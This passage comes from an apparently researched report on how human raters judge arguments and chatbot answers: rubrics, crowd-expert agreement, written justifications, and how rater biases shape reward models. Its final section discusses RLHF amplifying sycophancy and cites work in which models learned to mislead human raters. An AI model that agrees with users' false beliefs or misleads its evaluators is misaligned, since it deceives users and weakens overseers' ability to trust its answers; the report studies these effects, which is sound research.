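Four linguists tested the rubric in 14 pilot rounds. In the final version, raters give four scores instead of fifteen, for cogency, effectiveness, reasonableness and overall quality. The eleven narrower criteria appear beside them as yes-or-no questions, such as "Do the justifications provide enough support to draw a conclusion?", which raters read but don't have to answer. In the pilots, leaving out the answers made the task feel easier and didn't affect how much raters agreed.

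To test the rubric, Ng and colleagues had new crowd workers rate 200 of the 304 debate-portal arguments, with ten ratings per argument. The table compares the crowd's average scores with the experts'. The lower rows do the same for the GAQCorpus texts, with the four linguists as the experts.

| Alpha between crowd and expert averages | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
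| 2017 crowd, fifteen scores | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| New crowd, four scores | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| GAQCorpus, debate forums | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| GAQCorpus, restaurant reviews | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| GAQCorpus, questions and answers | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

The first row gives the figures Wachsmuth and colleagues published. Ng and colleagues instead list 0.38 for effectiveness and 0.13 for reasonableness. They may have recalculated the figures for the 200 arguments, or copied them from the wrong cells, since both figures appear under other headings in the original table. The new crowd did better either way.

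The simpler rubric probably explains some of the improvement, but the study can't show how much. Ng and colleagues used different workers, all native or fluent English speakers, and changed the wording, the examples and the number of scores at once. Some of the improvement could also be due to chance, since the two halves of the 2017 crowd got very different results with the same rubric.

On the new debate posts, agreement with the experts was no higher than 0.21. The posts were longer than many of the earlier arguments, the experts were different people, and raters now had five points on the scale instead of three. Inexperience may also have lowered the figure, because annotators worked through the debates first, then the questions and answers, and then the reviews. But inexperience can't be the whole explanation, since agreement fell again on the reviews. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*,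 the companion paper, concludes that the difficulty depends heavily on the type of text. A developer who tests a rubric on one kind of argument therefore can't assume that it will work on another.

The crowd's scores for different criteria also correlated with one another more strongly than the experts' did. On debate posts, the correlations between the crowd's average scores ranged from 0.83 to 0.96. This looks like a halo effect, and Ng and colleagues reasonably infer that the experts were more discerning. But the crowd's scores were averages of ten ratings and the experts' of at most three, and averaging more ratings by itself makes related scores correlate more strongly. The halo effect may therefore be smaller than the comparison suggests.

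### Marking essays

Teachers have used rubrics for far longer than AI developers have, largely because marks vary so much without them. Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, describe how 100 teachers marked the same essay without a rubric and gave it scores from 60 to the upper 90s out of 100. They cite Jonsson and Svingby's 2007 review, among other work, as reporting that teachers mark more reliably with a rubric. A guide from HEQCO (2020), Ontario's advisory council on higher education, draws on the same review. It describes rubrics with separate scores as often more accurate for judging individual students, and rubrics with one overall score as easier and cheaper for large-scale assessment. This advice is hard to apply to preference data, because developers need accurate judgments of individual answers and also need many of them.

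Rezaei and Lovorn tested whether people using a rubric mark for the right things, which is a separate question from whether they mark more reliably. They wrote two essays answering a question about economic globalization. One was well written but discussed globalization only in broad terms and didn't fully address any part of the question. The other answered every part and cited sources, but the researchers had deliberately added 20 errors of structure, spelling and grammar. More than 300 students each marked one of the essays out of 100, first without a rubric and then with one.

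| Average mark | Without rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Education students: polished essay that misses the question | 79.6 | 68.0 |
| Education students: full answer with errors | 72.8 | 58.5 |
| Lead of the polished essay | 6.8 | 9.5 |
| Business students: polished essay that misses the question | 67.8 | 58.4 |
| Business students: full answer with errors | 73.1 | 59.2 |
| Lead of the polished essay | −5.3 | −0.8 |

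With the rubric, both groups moved towards the polished essay. The education students, who already preferred it, came to prefer it more strongly, and the business students' preference for the full answer almost disappeared.

The rubric gave 10 points to writing mechanics, 25 to organization and clarity, and 65 to understanding and sources. The education students took an average of 41.5 points off the full answer, even though Rezaei and Lovorn had written it to deserve a high score. Mechanics and organization can account for at most 35 of those points, so at least 6.5 came off understanding or sources. The most likely explanation is that bad spelling lowered the marks for understanding, which is another example of the halo effect.

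The experiment used only two essays, and everyone marked them without the rubric first. Markers may have found more errors in the full answer because they were reading it for the second time. So the results don't prove that the rubric did harm, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a list of criteria is enough to make people judge more than the surface of a text.

### Lawyers with and without rubrics

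Few studies have had the same people judge the same material both with a rubric and by pairwise comparison. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with 51 practising US lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. They weren't lay raters, but legal analysis, like contested argument, has no answer key.

The researchers had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, write answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. They told it to make each answer excellent, good or intermediate on six dimensions at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer at each level. On roughly half of the tasks, the lawyer scored each answer with a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria that legal experts had written for that task. On the others, the lawyer picked the better answer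 in each of the three possible pairs, with no ties allowed.

| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Answer meant to be better came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks where the lawyers together ranked excellent above intermediate | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Average correlation between the pooled and intended rankings | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

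The gap in the correlations is so large because pooling judgments helped the lawyers' comparisons but not the ratings from Marcoci and colleagues' raters. Two lawyers favoured the same quality level 55.3% of the time, close to the 55.7% expected if each were right 66.9% of the time and their errors were independent. Independent errors mostly cancel out when 11 to 23 judgments are pooled for each comparison. Marcoci and colleagues' raters agreed far more often than their accuracy could explain. But the lawyers usually saw different versions of the answers, which would make their errors look independent even if they had similar tastes.

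Pooling couldn't fix the rubric scores because the two answers earned the same number of points in about three-quarters of comparisons on a single criterion. Even when an excellent answer was compared with an intermediate one, the excellent answer earned more points in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. Yang and colleagues examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that 80% matched one of the six dimensions, mostly completeness. A checklist of required points can easily miss whether a lawyer has thought a point through or merely mentioned it.

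Length may explain this apparent advantage of comparisons. In 99.3% of the pairs, the answer meant to be better was also longer, and a lawyer who always chose the longer answer would have outscored all the others. To test the effect of length, 12 of the lawyers judged 300 pairs again, with the weaker answer rewritten to be longer than the excellent one. The excellent answer's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

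To estimate how much of the original advantage was associated with length, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. Let Q be the advantage that doesn't depend on length and L the advantage from being longer. Then

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L and 0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

which gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. Length therefore accounts for 0.133 of the original 0.203 above chance, or about 66%. With equal lengths, the excellent answer would win 57% of the time. The estimate is imprecise, with a range from roughly 44% to 94%, and it isn't a pure measure of bias, because the longer rewritten answers may have contained more useful analysis.

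Yang and colleagues didn't repeat the rubric scoring with the rewritten answers, so it's unclear why the rubrics seemed to do badly. They may have missed real differences in quality, or they may have looked bad partly because they kept the lawyers from rewarding length, as a rubric should.

Nor can the design separate the format from the number of criteria, because both changed together.

| | One overall judgment | Several criteria |
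|---|---|---|
| Comparing two answers | Tested | Not tested |
| Scoring one answer | Not tested | Tested |

The lawyers may have done better with comparisons because comparing is easier than scoring, as other work on absolute ratings suggests. In that case, comparing two answers on several criteria might work better still. The lawyers may also have done better because an overall judgment takes in qualities nobody had thought to list. Filling the two empty cells would help decide between these explanations.

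The intended ranking may also have been wrong. When GPT-5.4 compared answers from neighbouring quality levels, it preferred the supposedly better one only 67% to 69% of the time. Lawyers with four to seven years' experience chose the intended winner in 74.3% of comparisons, while those with at least 20 years did so in 55.7%. Either the most senior lawyers were less careful, or they saw less merit in what the model added when asked for an excellent answer.

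### Checklists and separate scores for model answers

A checklist of yes-or-no questions should leave less room for a halo effect than a five-point scale, because raters are less likely to rely on a vague impression when checking whether an answer lists three reasons. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains such checklists for 1,147 pairs of model answers to requests for code, advice and other help. The researchers deliberately kept difficult pairs, including many where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Annotators wrote each checklist from the request alone, before seeing the answers, and could include unstated requirements, such as rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly people.

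Two people experienced in evaluating language models judged 100 of the pairs. They picked the right answer 92% of the time with human-written checklists and 61% of the time with checklists written by a language model. The raters were the same, so the choice of questions made a large difference. For one request for sexualized content about a real person, raters using the human-written checklist had to check whether the answer refused, while those using the model-written one had to check whether it supplied the requested details.

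Zhang and colleagues didn't test the raters without a checklist, so the 92% doesn't show that checklists help. The raters may even have done better with no checklist than with the bad ones. Checklist questions would also be harder to write for contested arguments. Anyone can check whether an answer avoids jargon, but to answer "Does the argument answer the most serious objection?", a rater has to know which objection that is.

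Other recent studies report high agreement when people score model answers on several criteria, but the figures are often less informative than they look. In *Play Favorites* (2025), three trained annotators scored each answer on several dimensions, and all three agreed 81% of the time. But the labels were highly skewed. If one label made up 93% of the data, three raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would also agree about 80% of the time. The annotators matched a better-trained team on 91% of labels in a sample of 210 answers, which is more reassuring, though the skew makes this easier too.

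In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators scored a model's summaries of legal issues from 1 to 5, and their agreement, measured by Gwet's coefficient, was at least 0.93 on every dimension. Nearly everything got top marks, and the paper warns that kappa is unstable on such data. The annotators clearly agreed that the output was good, but these scores don't show whether they could have agreed on which parts were bad.

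Pooling the criteria can also inflate agreement. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a pooled kappa of 0.836 between two computer science students who scored 20 tasks on four criteria. If two raters gave every task a 5 on two criteria and a 2 on the other two, their pooled kappa would be 1, even though they hadn't distinguished between the tasks. The students probably did better than that, but researchers should report agreement for each criterion separately.

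Agreement can vary widely between criteria in the same rubric. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts judged how far chatbot answers soothed, reframed or endorsed what an upset user had written. Kappa was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and only 0.40 for endorsing. A developer could use the first two scores with some confidence and rewrite the definition of the third. With a single overall score, the developer couldn't tell which definition to rewrite.

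Experts who give only an overall preference can agree moderately well too. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and two of them agreed 71.4% of the time (kappa of about 0.41). Agreement was higher on law than on the arts. The higher figures in the other studies don't show that rubrics double agreement, because the raters, materials and measures all differ.

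### Training the raters

Rezaei and Lovorn's data offer little reason to think that training raters would help, although they conclude that raters need it, as advocates of rubrics often do when results are poor. They expected the education students to be less impressed by polish than the business students, because the education students had studied assessment and knew about marking bias, but it was the education students who preferred the polished essay. Rezaei and Lovorn also cite a 1984 study by Charney, in which superficial features strongly influenced readers' judgments even after training with a rubric.

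Training may not always be necessary. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics* reports that Panadero and Jonsson's *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* (2020) found that many criticisms of rubrics lack empirical support, and found some evidence of untrained teachers using them successfully. But a rubric that helps a class understand an assignment may not make a crowd worker much more accurate when they have a minute to judge an argument.

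Calibration, in which raters score the same examples and discuss their differences, resolves some disagreements better than others. Ng and colleagues' linguists disagreed about arguments on trivial topics, such as whether Batman is better than Superman. Some marked them down because they thought the topic unworthy, while others gave extra credit because it is hard to argue seriously about such a topic. Raters can settle this by agreeing on a rule, but they can't use a rule to decide whether the post about firing squads is ironic. Even after the linguists had studied guidelines and taken part in calibration, their agreement on overall quality was only 0.29 to 0.34 in pilot rounds on the three kinds of text.

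The crowd workers had no such meetings. They did a small practice study before each new type of text, and a liaison passed on their feedback. This is probably closer to what a developer could provide for thousands of raters, so results from small teams that discuss every difficult case are a poor guide to how well a rubric will work at that scale.

Practice examples also need answers that don't come from the crowd's own votes, or raters may learn to match the majority, as Toledo and colleagues' workers may have done. An example with an identifiable mistake would work well, like the critique that mistook a statement about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs for a moral claim. It would work especially well if the flawed argument were also longer and better written than the one it was compared with.

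Lay people might instead learn to recognize bad reasoning in general. In *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a tutor that splits a student's argument into a claim, its evidence and the assumption linking them, then questions the weakest part. If a student says that a candidate is unfit for office because of a friend's scandals, the tutor asks for evidence that the friend has affected the candidate's conduct. Twenty people tried the tutor and rated it above ordinary language models. But people can rate a lesson highly without learning much from it, and a developer would need to know whether they judge unfamiliar arguments more accurately afterwards.

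## Does requiring a written justification help?

Crowd workers who had to justify their answers were more accurate in two experiments, but both used tasks with an answer key, such as judging whether a web page is relevant to a search. In other studies, giving reasons had no effect or moved people's preferences away from expert opinion. None of these studies had lay raters judge arguments.

### What a justification might do

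A developer could hope for four different benefits from written reasons, and each would need its own evidence.

| Possible benefit | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| Raters think harder | Careful raters become more accurate when they must give reasons, even if nobody reads them |
| Careless raters make an effort or leave | The improvement comes mainly from raters who would otherwise have clicked through |
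| Other people can check the judgment | Reviewers who see the reason catch more errors than reviewers who see only the choice |
| A model can learn from the reasons | A model trained on choices and reasons beats one trained on all the extra choices the same money would buy |

Requiring a written justification could raise accuracy by making raters think harder or by reducing cheating. Reducing cheating is worth less to a developer, because attention checks already remove many careless raters at little cost.

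McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, expected that requiring raters to give reasons would deter cheating, because inventing a plausible reason for a random answer should take as much effort as doing the job honestly. That was a fair assumption in 2016, but a rater can now have a chatbot write a plausible reason for either answer in seconds.

### Copying out the evidence

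McDonnell and colleagues had workers on Mechanical Turk judge how relevant 700 web pages were to particular searches. In one version, workers only rated each page on a four-point scale. In another, they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support their rating. In a third, one worker gave a rating with an excerpt, and four reviewers saw both and could confirm or change the rating. Each version produced five judgments per page, which the researchers compared with those of trained assessors.

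| | Judgment only | Judgment with excerpt | Excerpt shown to reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one judgment | 65% | 80% | 85% (after one review) |
| Accuracy of five judgments combined | 86% | 92% | 96% |
| Agreement (Fleiss's kappa, for several raters) | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The researchers ignored the content of the excerpts when they calculated the middle column. Requiring raters to copy something therefore seems to have helped by itself, by making them think more or cheat less.

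How much the excerpts helped is less certain, because the published figures don't fit together. For judgments without excerpts, a kappa of 0.61 means that two workers agreed on at least 80% of pages. If each was right only 65% of the time, they must have shared many errors, and a simple majority of five could have been right on at most 78% of pages. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the experiment in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* and give 84% for a majority vote. They combined votes on the four-point scale before reducing them to "relevant" or "not relevant", which may explain part of the gap. The figures for judgments with excerpts have the same problem. Every measure favours the excerpts, so they probably did help, but the 15-point gain for single judgments may be wrong.

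Workers may also have sorted themselves between the versions. Both versions paid five cents per judgment, so workers who expected copying an excerpt to take longer could skip that version or give up on it. If the careless workers left, the rest would look more accurate without having thought any harder. Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that equal pay may have distorted the comparison. They had lost more than half of the data by then, but in what remained, experienced workers did about the same share of the work in both versions. Accuracy was higher with excerpts both among workers who had completed at least 20 tasks (78.5%, against 63.0% without) and among the others (74.7% against 61.5%). But experienced workers aren't necessarily careful, so self-selection remains possible.

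The excerpts added little time once workers were used to the task. Experienced workers averaged 29 seconds per page with an excerpt and 27 without. They made up only 8% of the workers but supplied about half of the judgments. Kutlu and colleagues contrast this with a 2007 study by Zaidan and colleagues, in which marking the telling phrases in film reviews doubled the time three trusted annotators needed.

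The third version of the task tested whether other people can use a worker's reason to check a judgment. Reviewers corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced none of their own. In a pilot study, one worker marked a page "definitely not relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, but copied out an excerpt about dogs that needed a new home. The reviewer reversed the judgment. Because every reviewer saw an excerpt, the experiment can't show how much the excerpts helped. Reviewers who saw only the page and the first worker's choice might have caught the same errors.

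Reasons can also be used to filter workers, but the results conflict. When the researchers dropped workers whose excerpts had little in common with anyone else's, the accuracy of the combined judgments rose from 92% to 96%. When they tried the same filter in *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018), a larger study with about 25,000 judgments, it lowered accuracy.

Excerpts would suit arguments less well than web pages. Kutlu and colleagues noticed that an excerpt can prove a page is relevant but not that it is irrelevant. The useful part may be somewhere else on the page. The problem is worse for arguments, because a rater can copy out a false premise but not a missing premise or an unanswered objection.

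Raters of arguments would therefore have to explain their judgments in their own words, and the evidence that this helps is weaker. Kutlu and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Alonso in which many workers submitted unhelpful text when required to write open-ended feedback. They also cite a 2017 study by Chang and colleagues, in which asking for free-form justifications didn't by itself make workers more accurate at labelling images.

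### Explaining and reconsidering

In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) got a more encouraging result with free-form explanations. Workers read a sentence and decided whether it implied that a certain person had lived in a certain place, following detailed rules such as counting anyone who has held national office as having lived in that country. The 51 workers who only answered the questions were right 59% of the time. Another 116 answered each question, explained their answer, and then read an argument for the opposite answer, after which they could switch. Their first answers were right 66% of the time and their final answers 71%.

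Writing explanations is only one possible cause of the seven-point difference in first answers. Workers wrote each explanation after answering, so the writing could only have improved their answers to later questions. By then they had also read opposing arguments by the most accurate workers of a previous round, and may have learned the rules from those. Drapeau and colleagues say that separating the two effects would take further experiments, and that they can't rule out differences in which workers stayed.

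Drapeau and colleagues looked for the hardest sentences, and the right answer to every one they used was "yes". A worker who said "yes" every time would have scored 100%, so anything that made workers readier to say "yes" would have looked like better judgment.

Reading other people's reasons had mixed effects. In an early version of the system, almost as many workers abandoned a right answer after reading a bad argument as abandoned a wrong answer after reading a good one. Workers who saw arguments for both sides before answering did no better than workers who saw none, much as Palta and colleagues later found with commonsense questions. In another test, workers switched answers 46% of the time after reading an argument by the researchers, compared with 20% after reading one by another worker, but the share of switches that went to the right answer was about the same.

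To find workers who could tell good arguments from bad, Drapeau and colleagues then selected those who wrote more complex explanations, as measured by a formula based on word and sentence length. These workers were right 63% of the time at first and 78% after reconsidering. The full system, with this selection, reached 84% accuracy, while the best method of combining plain votes reached 64% on the same budget. Without the selection, the system was much less accurate. Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) tried the same selection on their own workers in *Cicero*, but it didn't improve quality. A developer who chose raters of arguments this way might also be selecting people who like complicated prose.

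Chen and colleagues replaced the single opposing argument with a live conversation, pairing workers who had given different answers and letting them argue by text message. On much the same questions about where people had lived, accuracy rose by 16.7 points, compared with 6.8 points for workers who read one prepared argument. Only 38 workers took part in the conversations and 12 in the comparison group. A conversation took an average of 225 seconds of working time, compared with 14 seconds for reading and reconsidering.

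On a word puzzle, conversation raised accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%. Players had to find a word related to one of several clues but to none of the forbidden words. In an easy example, the clues are "suit" and "tie", the forbidden words are "corporation" and "speed", and the choices are "business", "card" and "knot". The answer is "card", because "business" relates to "corporation" and a knot is a unit of speed. Once one player explains this, the other can easily see that it is right. The marriage puzzle favoured discussion for the same reason, but many arguments on open questions can't be checked so easily. Schaekermann et al. (2018) make a related criticism of earlier work on exchanging reasons, which mostly measured correctness and assumed that every disagreement could be resolved.

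### Who will read the reason

Psychologists have studied a similar question under the name of accountability, which means expecting to have to justify one's judgment to someone. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), the standard review, examines when accountability reduces bias, has no effect, or makes bias worse. In an interview published by Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. Accountability helps only when people expect, before they decide, to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to defend something they have already said or done.

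These conditions rest on the idea that people look for the easiest way to satisfy their audience. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) sets out a model with three strategies. If people know what the audience thinks and haven't committed themselves, they adopt a position it will accept. If they don't know, they have to anticipate objections from several directions, which makes them more self-critical. If they have already committed themselves, they put their effort into defending what they said.

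Preference data is often collected under the wrong conditions for written justification to help. A rater who picks an answer and then explains the choice has already committed to it, at least on the first item. On later items, the rater expects to have to explain, which may encourage some thought before choosing. Knowing what the audience prefers can also be a problem. Workers in the study by Toledo and colleagues learned what the majority preferred from the alerts they received after failing test questions, and according to the model, people who know this will conform. If they are then asked for reasons, they might give better excuses for the majority's choice.

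A developer could meet Tetlock's conditions fairly cheaply by telling raters at the start that a competent person whose opinions they won't learn will read a sample of their reasons. Raters could also write about both arguments before they choose. It is hard to say whether anonymous crowd workers would respect such a reader.

### When giving reasons makes preferences worse

Writing reasons before rating can make lay ratings agree less with those of experts. In Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 students tasted and rated strawberry jams. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports that there were five jams, and that half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one before rating it. The ratings of those who wrote reasons agreed less with the experts' ratings than the other students' did.

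In a second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less closely than those of students who did neither. The result for attributes is similar to that of the lawyers' experiment, where detailed rubrics did poorly, although the two experiments used very different materials.

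Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people who analyse their reasons may focus on criteria that don't deserve much weight, then base their preference on them. In a follow-up, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) add that people can change their attitude because a reason against it happens to come to mind. They concede that the new attitude might be better informed, but argue that people left to themselves often form satisfactory preferences anyway.

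Giving reasons doesn't always make judgments worse. Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009), in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*, had some participants give reasons before rating the options in a complex decision, and found no significant differences between the conditions. This wasn't a direct replication of the jam study, so it shows only that the harm doesn't occur with every kind of judgment.

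Arguments also differ from jam in how easily people can explain their judgments. People can prefer one jam without being able to say why, so their written reasons may have little to do with the taste. An argument consists of stated reasons, and a rater who notices an irrelevant premise can usually say so. Requiring a justification is riskier when a lay rater senses a flaw but can't name it. A rater might feel that an argument about crime statistics doesn't fully support its conclusion, be unable to explain the gap, and write that the argument "has more facts" because that is easy to say. Habernal and Gurevych's workers gave this kind of reason most often. If raters change their choices to fit the reasons they can put into words, a required justification could strengthen the preference for length and statistics.

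### Reasons in preference data

Some public preference datasets, including Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3, contain reasons that annotators wrote in their own words. Developers can discard choices whose explanations contradict them or would fit any pair of answers. But high agreement among the remaining choices wouldn't show that writing reasons had improved anyone's judgment. Testing that would require a second group of annotators to judge the same pairs without giving reasons.

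Developers could also train on the reasons themselves. Drapeau and colleagues note that highlighted passages have improved some text and image classifiers. But a standard reward model learns only from which answer won, so developers would have to change the training method to benefit. The reasons would also have to be worth the extra time. If explaining a choice takes as long as making one, as it did for Zaidan and colleagues' annotators, an annotator could make two unexplained choices in the time it takes to make and explain one.

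Researchers can also learn how raters reach a choice by recording how they read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) did this with 300 people recruited online and 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's data on helpfulness. They blurred the text except where the reader pointed the mouse. Three people judged each pair, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.25. Afterwards, each rater picked a reason for the choice from a list: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful, or other.

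Raters reread part of the text in 54% of trials. Those who agreed with one another reread more often, while those who disagreed switched between the two answers more often, read more slowly and took longer paths through the text. These are only associations. A close call probably causes both hesitation and disagreement, so telling raters not to hesitate would not help.

The reasons raters gave were less informative. The association between the reason a rater picked and agreement fell just short of significance (p = 0.055), even before correcting for the number of tests the researchers ran. The test also appears to check whether some of the five reasons go with more agreement than others, which wouldn't directly show whether two raters who pick the same reason are more likely to agree. Picking a reason from a list after making a choice takes much less thought than writing an explanation, so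 the result is weak evidence about the value of writing one.

Raters re-read the answer they went on to choose in 38% of trials and the one they rejected in 25%. Among those who re-read anything, 74% returned last to the answer they went on to choose, which suggests that they were confirming their choice. Asking raters to explain only why the winner is better would give them another reason to do this. A developer could instead ask for the best point in the losing argument, which would send raters back to the answer they rejected.

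Raters also tended not to finish reading answers, especially the ones they rejected. Writers often address objections at the end, so a rater who stops early may miss the replies. de Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later part of each answer. Asking raters to explain how each argument deals with the main objection would serve the same purpose and give a reviewer something to check.

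### A test on arguments

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would need pairs of arguments in which one is known to be better. They could take some pairs from problems with answer keys, like those of Marcoci and colleagues, and write others in which one argument is longer and more polished but contains a definite mistake. They would randomly assign lay raters to one of four conditions after they had accepted the job, pay everyone the same hourly rate, and report how many dropped out of each group.

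| Condition | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Choose only | How well raters do without any request for reasons |
| Choose after a delay as long as writing would take | Whether extra time is enough |
| Choose, then write a reason | The effect of the usual procedure |
| Write about both arguments for an unknown reader, then choose | Whether accountability before the decision works better |

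The main comparison would be how often raters chose the better argument when they had to write reasons and when they didn't, regardless of what they wrote. If the improvement disappeared among raters who passed attention checks, requiring reasons would mainly be deterring careless work. If raters who wrote reasons chose the longer, flawed arguments more often, Wilson and Schooler's worry would apply. A second group of raters could then review the choices, half of them with the written reasons and half without, to measure how much the reasons help others find errors.

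The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose raters who only choose are right 62% of the time, like Marcoci and colleagues' crowd, and writing a reason raises this to 67%. The researchers would need about 1,430 independent judgments in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. They would need more in practice, because judgments by the same rater or about the same pair aren't independent. A few hundred raters per condition, each making 20 judgments, would probably be enough.

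## What do these errors do to a model trained on the ratings?

Random errors make it harder for a model to learn from its raters, and biases that raters share can teach it the wrong thing. Researchers have traced two shared biases, a preference for long answers and a dislike of expressed doubt, from preference data into reward models and trained models. Developers now rely more on experts, rubrics and answers that a program can check, but somebody still has to judge the reasoning in answers to open questions.

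### Random slips and a shared bias

Suppose a sound argument should beat an unsound one in 90% of comparisons. The odds are 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so a reward model should give the sound argument a lead of 2.2 points. Now suppose raters record the wrong choice 20% of the time, purely by accident. The sound argument wins if a rater favours it and records this correctly, or favours the other one and slips:

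0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The lead halves to ln(0.74 / 0.26), or about 1.05, but the sound argument still scores higher. With enough comparisons, the reward model will rank the two correctly.

A shared bias, by contrast, can make raters favor the unsound argument. Suppose soundness adds 0.5 to the log-odds that raters choose an argument, and a hedged style subtracts 0.8. When a sound but hedged argument meets an unsound but confident one, the log-odds are 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and the sound argument wins only about 43% of the time. Without the penalty for hedging, it would win about 62% of the time, which is also how often Marcoci and colleagues' crowd chose the more accurate rationale.

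| Raters voting on each pair | Sound argument wins, random slips | Sound argument wins, bias against hedging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 43% |
| 5 | 89% | 36% |
| 25 | over 99% | 22% |
| 101 | over 99% | 7% |

With the bias, adding raters makes the wrong verdict more certain. A developer who labels each pair by the majority vote of 25 raters will record a win for the unsound argument 78% of the time, which gives it a lead of 1.24 points instead of 0.3. Training on the individual votes would keep the lead at 0.3, but collecting more votes would not reverse it.

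Raters needn't influence one another for this to happen. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who work under the same stressful conditions may each be biased in the same direction. They present this as a hypothesis and give a plan for testing it. Most public evidence of strain comes from people who review harmful content rather than compare answers.

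Random slips are probably not spread evenly either. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. If raters slipped on 40% of such pairs, the sound argument would win 58% of the time and its lead would be only 0.32. The sound argument would still rank higher, but a developer would need many more votes to establish that.

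### Why training increases the rewarded style

Developers usually train a model to earn high scores while penalizing it for straying far from its original behaviour. In theory, the best solution has a simple form. For each possible answer,

new probability = old probability × exp(β × score) / Z

where β is the strength of the training and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to work out when training makes a trait more common. If the training is light, the trait spreads whenever answers that have it score higher on average than answers that lack it. It doesn't matter whether the trait itself earned the higher scores. Having the original model write many answers and keeping the one with the highest score has a similar effect, without any further training.

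Shapira and colleagues prove that a particular bias in raters' choices determines whether the reward will favour agreeing with a user's false beliefs. In their experiments, gaps in reward between responses that agreed and those that did not were common and changed the model's behaviour in every set-up they tried.

Training on the scores from the hedging example can affect how often a model's arguments are sound. Suppose the original model writes sound and unsound arguments equally often, and hedges 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones because careful reasoning tends to come with caveats.

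| Strength of training (β) | Sound arguments | Hedged arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 47% | 40% |
| 2 | 45% | 30% |
| 5 | 61% | 9% |

Light training makes sound arguments rarer, even though soundness raises an argument's score, because the original model writes many confident, unsound arguments that outscore the sound but hedged ones. With stronger training, the few arguments that are both sound and confident come to make up most of the output, and the share of sound arguments recovers. By then the model hardly ever hedges, even when the evidence is thin. Real training only approximates the formula, and a weaker link between soundness and hedging would remove the initial drop in sound arguments, but hedging would become rarer in any case.

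*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that human approval of a model's answers can rise without the answers becoming more correct.

### How far raters agree about chatbot answers

Early preference data had moderate agreement at best. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters who compared summaries agreed 72% of the time. Taking the majority of three raters increased their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, so some of the error was random. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, the raters who supplied the training data agreed 72.6% of the time. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported about 63% agreement between researchers and crowd workers, whom the company had chosen for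 the quality of their conversations rather than for agreement with researchers or each other. If chance agreement is 50%, then 72% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.44 and 63% to about 0.26.

Later figures aren't consistently higher. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed 61.65% of the time on a single overall verdict, and 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. Agreement was close to 80% on 300 pairs in *TaP* (2025). In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers rated assistants' answers, and alpha between one worker and the average of the others was 0.32.

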